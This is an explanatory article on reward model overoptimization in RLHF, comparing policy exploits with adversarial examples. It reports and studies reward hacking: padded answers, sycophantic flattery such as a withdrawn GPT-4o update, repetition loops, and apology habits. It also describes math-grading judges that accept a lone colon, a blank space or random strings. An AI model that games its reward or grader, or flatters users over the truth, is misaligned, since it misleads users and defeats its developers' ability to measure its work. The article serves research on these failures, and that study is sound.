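# Do language models trained against a fixed reward model find adversarial examples or milder exploits?

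## Two ways to find text that a reward model overrates

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model's responses keep scoring higher during training while getting worse. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model toward the responses people prefer. Paying people to judge every response would cost far too much, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, and if training runs long enough, the language model produces text that scores well but is padded, repetitive, flattering or degenerate.

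Image classifiers fail in a way that looks similar. An attacker can alter a photograph imperceptibly and make a classifier label it as something else with near-total confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In both cases, an optimizer runs against a fixed network and finds inputs that the network gets badly wrong.

It matters whether these are the same failure, because adversarial examples have been hard to fix. The speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, counted more than nine thousand papers in ten years and described very limited progress, even on simple image classifiers. That record is a fair guide to the difficulty of the problem if an overtrained language model has found the same kind of error. If it has found milder exploits written in ordinary language, people who read samples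 have some chance of catching them and labeling them as bad.

An exploit here is a response, or a habit of responding, that the reward model scores well above its real quality. Exploits can be readable, meaning they are in ordinary language, or non-linguistic, meaning any human reader would recognize them as gibberish.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added linear layer, which lets it read a prompt together with a complete response and output a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers now also prompt ordinary language models to act as judges, but Lambert notes that these tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

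The training data are comparisons. A labeler sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks the better one. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into ratings, puts the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize

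$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds that one beats the other. Here a lead of 1 point amounts to a prediction that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A lead of 5 points amounts to 99.3%.

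The score is noisy even on ordinary text. To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labelers' rankings predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

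The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and a raw score of +17, for example, means little without another response to compare it with. The loss also covers only responses that labelers compared. In the InstructGPT work, most of these came from earlier versions of the same language model, so they were fluent text. The loss doesn't directly determine the score of a page of scrambled tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The network still gives such a page a score, which depends on how the network generalizes.

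### Training a policy against the score

Developers now freeze the reward model, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and train the language model against it. The literature calls the language model under training the policy and treats it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training repeats one loop many thousands of times. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring responses likelier and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Lambert condenses the update into one line:

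$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Moving the weights along the gradient makes response $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move them and whether to move along the gradient or against it.

Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute $A$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the expected score with an extra network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*). Suppose four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 8. The mean is 4, and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and +1.7. The update makes the fourth response more likely and the others less likely, whether the 8 reflects a good answer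 or a mistake by the reward model.

The whole procedure maximizes one objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the base probability of a response. The second term is an optional penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's distribution has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made $e^{20}$ times more likely (a factor of nearly 500 million) loses 2 points of score. When $\beta$ is above zero, the best possible policy is the starting policy reweighted by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, a closed form given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online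 Preference Optimisation* (2024).

Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to reduce overoptimization, but experiments on overoptimization often leave it out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set $\beta$ to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues set it to zero while training their attacks. PPO and GRPO still clip each update to keep the policy close to its recent version. This slows the policy's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move.

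Freezing the reward model lets exploits persist, because the model keeps overrating whatever it overrated at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games, normally kept collecting human comparisons of the agent's latest behavior and refitting the reward model during training. When they instead used only comparisons gathered at the start, results were poor and sometimes bizarre. On Pong, an agent might learn to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it would play extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Fresh comparisons would have shown those volleys to labelers, whose judgments could then have corrected the reward model.

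### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They held an image classifier's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make the classifier output a label they had chosen. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, a well-known classifier labeled every altered photograph an ostrich.

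A cheaper method followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each pixel and moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised the error:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In this formula $J$ is the classifier's error, $\theta$ its fixed weights and $y$ the correct label. On handwritten digits, one such step caused one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They attribute this to the large number of pixels in an image. If the weights of a linear model have average size $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so small changes to many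 pixels can add up to a large change in the output.

Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Their adversarial changes were less than a tenth as large and brought accuracy to zero. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. This matters for language models because reinforcement learning also searches by sampling, although the distribution it samples from changes during training.

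Both of these attacks start from a real image and stay close to it. This is convenient for researchers, because a barely altered photograph keeps its correct label and nobody has to check it, but an adversarial example doesn't have to be made this way. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) drops the limit on the size of the change and counts any image that looks realistic to people and that the classifier gets wrong, which makes the small-change version a special case. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar contest. Attackers could submit any picture that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and they won if the defending model confidently gave the wrong answer. Usage varies, and *SCOOTER* (2025), which criticizes the literature as imprecise, offers a formal definition that still requires a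 reference image. A policy writes its response from scratch, without a reference, so if such a response is adversarial at all, it is adversarial in the broader, unrestricted sense.

An adversarial input is one that is found by searching for a model's errors and on which the model is confidently wrong. A reward model gives scores, not labels, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. If a bad response scores 5 points higher than a good one, the reward model in effect predicts with 99.3% confidence that a person would choose the bad one.

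The word "adversarial" can also refer to intent, and disagreements about overoptimization sometimes depend on which sense is meant. Gao and colleagues discuss four variants of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reserve "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they judged their own models too weak for that. They attribute the declines in quality they observed mainly to optimization pushing the reward model outside the range of its training data, as when longer answers are better up to a point but the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond it. An input can still be adversarial in the sense used for images without any intent on the policy's part, since the gradient steps that alter an image's pixels have no intent either.

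### The two searches compared

| | Training a policy | Searching over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The policy's weights, shared by all prompts | The text or image itself, usually one at a time |
| Feedback | One score per sampled response | The gradient of the score, where there is one; otherwise scores from trial changes |
| Starting point | The fluent responses of the starting policy | A real input, or random tokens or pixels |
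| Limits | KL penalty, clipping, number of samples | Size of the allowed change, number of steps |

It is easy to argue that these are one phenomenon. The FAR.AI talk describes an attack on a classifier as its training procedure with the gradient taken for the input instead of the parameters. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, makes the same observation and warns that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs is not safe to use for steering an enormous search through unnatural ones. Training a policy against a frozen reward model fits that description well.

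The searches nonetheless receive very different information. An attacker with access to an image classifier's weights gets a derivative for every pixel at every step, while a policy in training gets one number per response. The gradient in the policy's update runs through its own weights, not through the reward model, which could be any black box that returns a score. Text also makes the attacker's job harder because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. According to the talk, the gradient method that works on images therefore does not carry over directly to language models, and attackers need other ways to search.

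The starting point may matter even more. With roughly 100,000 possible tokens at each position, there are about $10^{5000}$ possible responses of a thousand tokens. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, each batch held 512 responses, 8 for each of 64 prompts, all sampled from the current policy. A string with a base probability of $10^{-300}$ will not turn up among 512 samples, or even 512 billion. Training can reach it in stages, but only if the policy samples the intermediate strings and they score above the average of their groups. An input search that starts from random tokens doesn't need the policy to sample those intermediate strings.

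### Four tests for an exploit

The most direct test is whether a reader can see that the text is bad. Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to sort earlier attacks on reward models and language-model judges, classing length and flattery as readable and structured gibberish that disrupts a judge's evaluation template as non-linguistic. They add that a long, flattering response may seem more thorough even to a careful human reader. The contest rules of Brown and colleagues required human judges to agree unanimously on what a picture showed, and an ambiguous picture did not count as an attack. By that standard, a high-scoring page of gibberish is clearly an adversarial input, but a padded answer that some labelers would prefer might not qualify.

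Exploits also differ in whether they work on one prompt or many. The pixel changes of Szegedy and colleagues were specific to single images, but attackers have also built universal perturbations, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes as misleading a model on many inputs at once. This distinction is less informative for trained policies, because a policy uses the same weights for every prompt. Training therefore favors habits that raise reward on many prompts, and an exploit that survives training will tend to work across prompts whether it is an adversarial example or something milder.

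A third check is to test the exploit on other reward models. If it works only on the reward model used in training, it probably depends on accidents of that network's weights. If it works on several, the likelier cause is something the networks share, such as a bias in the human comparisons. Transfer doesn't prove that an exploit is of the milder kind, though, because adversarial images also transfer. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to cause errors in one network, then tested them on a smaller network, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The smaller network made no errors on digits altered with larger random noise.

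The last test is the size of the gap between score and quality, which requires a measure of quality other than the score. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but these experiments need so many that collecting them would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. Since only differences in score are meaningful, they shifted each reward model's scale so that the starting policy averaged zero. They used the gap between the proxy and gold scores to measure how much the policy had exploited the proxy.

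The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can fail to detect overrated text, particularly gibberish. The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues list substantial correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic setting might not transfer to the real one. Where proxy and gold share an error, the measured gap between their scores is too small. If both overrate the same meaningless string, the experiment counts it as a real improvement.

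## What overtrained language models write

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) contains an early and detailed record of overoptimized text. The researchers used PPO to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, against a reward model for short summaries. The reward model worked fairly well on ordinary summaries. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time.

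They then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of this reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near their starting point and others moved far from it. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones labelers liked less.

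Eight of the published samples come from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. For a post about a broken refrigerator, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then added that this was "negatively effecting" the lease and ended with a plea for help. All eight samples follow much the same template and contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght wise" or "thoghtwise", the insult "dumbass" and the abbreviation "pls". Six mention an attempted compromise, but none of the human-written summaries of the same posts do. Stiennon and colleagues call the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of each post.

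The starting policy would never have written this. The summaries are about 50 tokens long, so 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, which means training made a typical token about 150 times more likely. For a whole summary the factor is about $10^{108}$, so training must have reached this style in stages.

The summaries are plainly bad, and they share the same habits on every prompt shown. They are still understandable, and a reader can match each one to its post, so they count as readable exploits, though strange ones. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and a reward model trained on such posts might well favor a stubborn culprit, a failed compromise and a request for advice. It's harder to see why any labeler would have favored "thoght wise", which looks more like a quirk of this reward model's weights. Scoring the same summaries with an independently trained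 reward model would help test that explanation.

A decline in quality doesn't show whether a language model has found adversarial examples or milder exploits. Stiennon and colleagues also observed overoptimization with ROUGE, a formula that rates a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When they sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model. ROUGE has no learned weights to exploit, so quality can rise and then fall under optimization without any adversarial example in the sense used for image classifiers.

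### Padding

Length is the best-measured exploit. The reward models in the summarization project were already biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the shorter version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three tasks. WebGPT consists of general questions that call for long answers, with human preference labels. Stack consists of technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD consists of conversations with machine-generated preferences. For each task they sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores within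 each bin:

$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}}-\bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number, and $\bar r_b$ is the average score in the bin. If training makes responses better at a given length, scores rise within the bins. If it only makes responses longer, scores within each bin stay level while responses move into higher-scoring bins. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82, and the non-length gain was 0.02.

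| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting policy, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting policy, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15.1%. Stack probably has the largest share because its responses were already close to the length limit when training began.

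The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues dropped the learned reward model and rewarded each response with $1-|\ell/L-1|$, where $\ell$ is its length and $L$ a target. This length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The win rates come from language models that stand in for human judges. These models may favor longer responses, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy produced longer answers on WebGPT than the length-only reward did (141 tokens against 118) yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra space with description. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

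Padding is much milder than an adversarial example. It is readable, works across prompts, and appeared with three reward models trained on three different kinds of preference data. The gap between score and quality also seems modest, since the simulated judges still preferred the trained policies to the starting ones. The reward models' scores were closely tied to length, with a correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little about quality other than length.

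### Flattery

Flattering a user, unlike padding an answer, may require saying something false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They found it consistently in five AI assistants across four kinds of open-ended task. They looked for its source in existing preference data, where responses that agreed with a user's views were more likely to win comparisons. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing responses against a reward model sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

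To the extent that labelers prefer agreeable falsehoods, a reward model that scores such falsehoods highly is correctly predicting their preferences. The error is in the labels, so any reward model trained on similar labels should share it. An image classifier that labels a slightly altered photograph an ostrich is different, because people looking at the photograph would not make that mistake.

Later work has narrowed the claim about the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The labels seem to favor flattery only in some places. A weak tendency in the labels could still become a strong one in a trained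 policy. Something similar happened with length, since the preference data favored longer responses only slightly but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length.

The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and soon withdrew because the model had become extremely sycophantic. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert quotes a reply to a user who felt like both a god and a prophet. It began "That's incredibly powerful" and credited the user with "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God." Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behavior when they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

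The reply is readable, and a detached reader would probably object to it even if the user didn't. But it is weak evidence about reward models, because it comes without a score and we don't know which part of training produced it. Lambert urges caution about a comparable case. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and many people blamed too much RLHF. The choice of training data and the instructions developers gave the deployed models also shaped that behavior.

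### Repetition and apologies

Longer training against a small reward model can produce text that no labeler would prefer. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They had trained the proxy on preference labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. The proxy score rose throughout the policy's training, but the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps.

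Their sample responds to a request for an example of a company that gives back to the community, but never names one. It opens with grammatical sentences about evaluating companies by their donations and sponsorships, then advises that companies "should ensure compliance and ensure integrity", and ends in a loop. The last hundred words only repeat "and", "ensure", "quality", "integrity" and "compliance". The response scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

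The two numbers are on different scales, but the proxy overrated text that the gold model did not, even though the gold model supplied all of the proxy's training labels. This suggests that the error came from how the proxy generalized rather than from the labels, which makes this exploit closer to adversarial images than padding or flattery is. The text is still made of common English words and begins as a passable answer, so an exploit's readability is an unreliable guide to where the error came from.

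*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and continued until training collapsed. Apologies are ordinary language, and a habit of apologizing can work on any prompt. The reward model's preference could have come from, for instance, comparisons in which the politer answer was also the better one, but the case study doesn't trace it to particular training data. It also doesn't compare the score with a second reward model's, so it's unclear whether other reward models would have rewarded the same habit.

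### Which samples reach print

Researchers choose which samples to publish, and striking ones make better illustrations. Yang and colleagues call theirs an extreme example, and the apology is a single case. Such samples show that a policy can end up writing this way, but not how often that happens or what share of a policy's responses look like the published one.

Researchers also have to notice an exploit before they can report it. For part of their analysis, Huang, Xia and colleagues took 100 prompts and sorted responses from training by hand, collecting eight exploits and eight normal responses for each prompt. These exploits were therefore recognizable, but sorting by hand misses any exploit that the sorters don't recognize. Even a visible exploit can go unexamined for years. According to Singhal and colleagues, earlier studies had noticed that RLHF made responses longer but largely dismissed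 this as an artifact of PPO.

Published samples may also underrepresent non-linguistic exploits, not only subtle ones. Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL divergence during training and treat a very large value as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model. If a run ends in gibberish, they may fix the settings and start again without publishing anything. The same chapter gives the repetition of rare tokens as an example of overoptimization and attributes it to artifacts of reward model training, but doesn't connect it to a particular run.

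### Graders that accept a single symbol

The examples so far involve judgments of quality, but developers also train policies on problems with known answers, such as mathematics problems, where the grader only has to compare a response with a reference answer. Hand-written rules can do this, but they often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that standard rules recognized only 86% of correct responses on average. A language model can make the comparison instead, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the model judges that the answers match and 0 if it doesn't. The grading model's weights stay fixed during training, like those of a frozen reward model.

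Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run of this kind that collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that open a solution, such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently accepted these.

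The researchers then tried a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon as responses. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the same judge accepted "Solution" 90.5% of the time, a lone colon 90.8% of the time and a blank space 89.0% of the time. The training run had produced the opening phrases, which are readable, but the researchers chose the symbols themselves. So the paper is good evidence that the symbols fool judges, but not that a policy would find them.

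Other judges made the same mistake, though less often. GPT-4o accepted the blank space on 35.9% of the GSM8K problems, and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted it on 57.7% of a harder set called MATH. Since the models came from different developers, an accident of one network's weights is unlikely to explain the mistake. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate on GSM8K, averaged over all ten phrases and symbols they tested, fell from 87.6% to 0.0%. The problem seems to lie in how the judge processes the question rather than in any special property of a colon.

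This weakness was also easy to patch, at least for the ten known strings, while vulnerability to adversarial images has been much harder to fix. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to the training data for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The resulting judge accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time on average, even though some were symbols unlike anything in the added data.

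In experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the policy found the symbols without help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on math problems, using a two-stage grader. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, then a language model, called a verifier, rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. One verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for the job. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but during the policy's training, the reward it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given the same responses fell.

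Most of the exploits were of two types. In one, the policy's final answer was a single symbol such as "{". For a problem whose correct answer was 0.3, the verifier's written reasoning treated the brace as {0.3}, a set containing the right number, and the verifier accepted it. In the other, the answer was several lines of random letters, digits and punctuation. One such string received full credit where the correct answer was 2039191. The verifier copied out the string, with no other reasoning, and then marked it equivalent to the correct answer.

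This is a clear exception to the pattern of readable exploits. Nobody had changed the objective to encourage gibberish or told the policy to attack its grader. But the setting differed from ordinary RLHF in several ways. The policy started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The verifier received only the final answer extracted from each response, so the policy did not have to write a page of gibberish to get the reward. The reward was also yes-or-no, so a wrong but sensible answer got no more credit than any other wrong answer.

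The policy also didn't need to find one particular string. Huang, Zeng and colleagues later built 13 types of attack by hand, starting from the two that the policy had discovered, and tried them on a range of verifiers. One type was a random string of 1,000 characters, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted 10.6% of the time. This verifier's errors were common enough to find by chance, unlike the rarely hit "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described.

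| Verifier | Accepts lone symbols | Accepts random strings | Did the policy exploit it in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, which outputs a verdict without written reasoning | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

The first row of the table is the most surprising. Before fine-tuning, the verifier accepted random strings about twice as often as it did afterward, and lone symbols nearly as often, but the policy trained against it never learned to write either. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect their policies were too weak to exploit it and expect stronger ones to be a greater risk. A healthy training run is poor evidence that a grader has no such errors, because the policy may not have found them.

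## Experiments with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues measured how output quality changes during training, which published samples from overtrained policies don't show. They did this for a range of proxy reward models, using their 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters.

They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The starting policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. A larger $n$ means more optimization. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the starting policy is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

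### Two fitted curves

With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The $\alpha$ terms describe the early improvement and the $\beta$ terms the later decline (these $\beta$s have nothing to do with the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the starting policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls off more slowly after its peak and gets back to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence. It can't hold very early in training, because its slope at zero is infinite.

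Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score.

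That similarity is evidence about what kind of error the policies were exploiting. Best-of-n can only return text that the starting policy wrote, and it makes any given response at most $n$ times more likely, while PPO can build up a new style in stages, as it did with the summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues. If PPO had been finding a stranger class of error that best-of-n couldn't reach, its gold score should have been much lower than best-of-n's at the same proxy score, but it wasn't in the range that Gao and colleagues plotted.

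### What a gradual decline suggests

Some loss from optimizing a proxy is unavoidable and harmless. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

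If signal and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart and use it to interpret the $\alpha$ term. Causal Goodhart, in which the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, should look similar in their data.

Regressional Goodhart can make gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but it can't turn them into losses. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise violated the assumptions behind that result or something else caused the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the policy drifting beyond the proxy's training data, which they call extremal Goodhart, and they interpret the $\beta$ term as measuring this drift's effect. But the assumptions about noise would also fail if the proxy made rare, enormous errors, as it would on a pocket of adversarial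 text.

The shape of the curve is some evidence against such pockets. A policy that finds a string the proxy scores far above any normal response should switch to it quickly, and the gold score should fall abruptly, at a point that varies between runs depending on when the policy first samples the string. The fitted curves instead bend smoothly, and their coefficients change smoothly with the proxy's size. $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ was nearly the same for all proxies, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ was smaller for larger ones. Many modest errors that accumulate as the policy drifts would produce this pattern. But the gold score did collapse in the run by Yang and colleagues that ended in a loop of "quality" and "integrity".

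In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy didn't overoptimize more. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. If overoptimization were a search for hidden flaws in the proxy, one might expect a more capable policy to find them sooner. Huang, Zeng and colleagues do expect stronger policies to pose a greater risk to their math verifiers, and two policy sizes are too few to rule that out.

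Better proxies were also harder to overoptimize. Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely learned anything. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size. If so, proxies would differ from image classifiers, which can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered ones.

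*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) casts doubt on the link between a judge's accuracy and its robustness in training. It studies language models that judge responses by generating text, with a learned gold model as the reference. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed test sets than judges that only gave a verdict, but policies trained against the reasoning judges were usually worse. Larger judges did produce better policies, so scale helped in both studies.

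### What the average hides

These curves are all averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also published the best-of-n answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
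| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score fluctuates and doesn't follow the average curve. The reward model scores the correct answer highest among 10 samples, but scores worse answers higher when more samples are drawn. The answers stay readable throughout, which is expected because every candidate comes from the starting policy.

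An average can therefore hide abrupt failures on single prompts if they happen at different points. It can also hide rare failures, since a disastrous answer to one prompt in a thousand hardly changes the mean. It is less likely to hide a universal exploit, because if a trained policy learned a string that worked on every prompt, all the scores would change together and the change would be visible in the average.

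The last row shows a different problem, a small example of an error that the proxy and gold model share. The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, so by its standard the most heavily optimized answer was also the best, but a person who knows the riddle would disagree.

### Errors that one reward model has and another lacks

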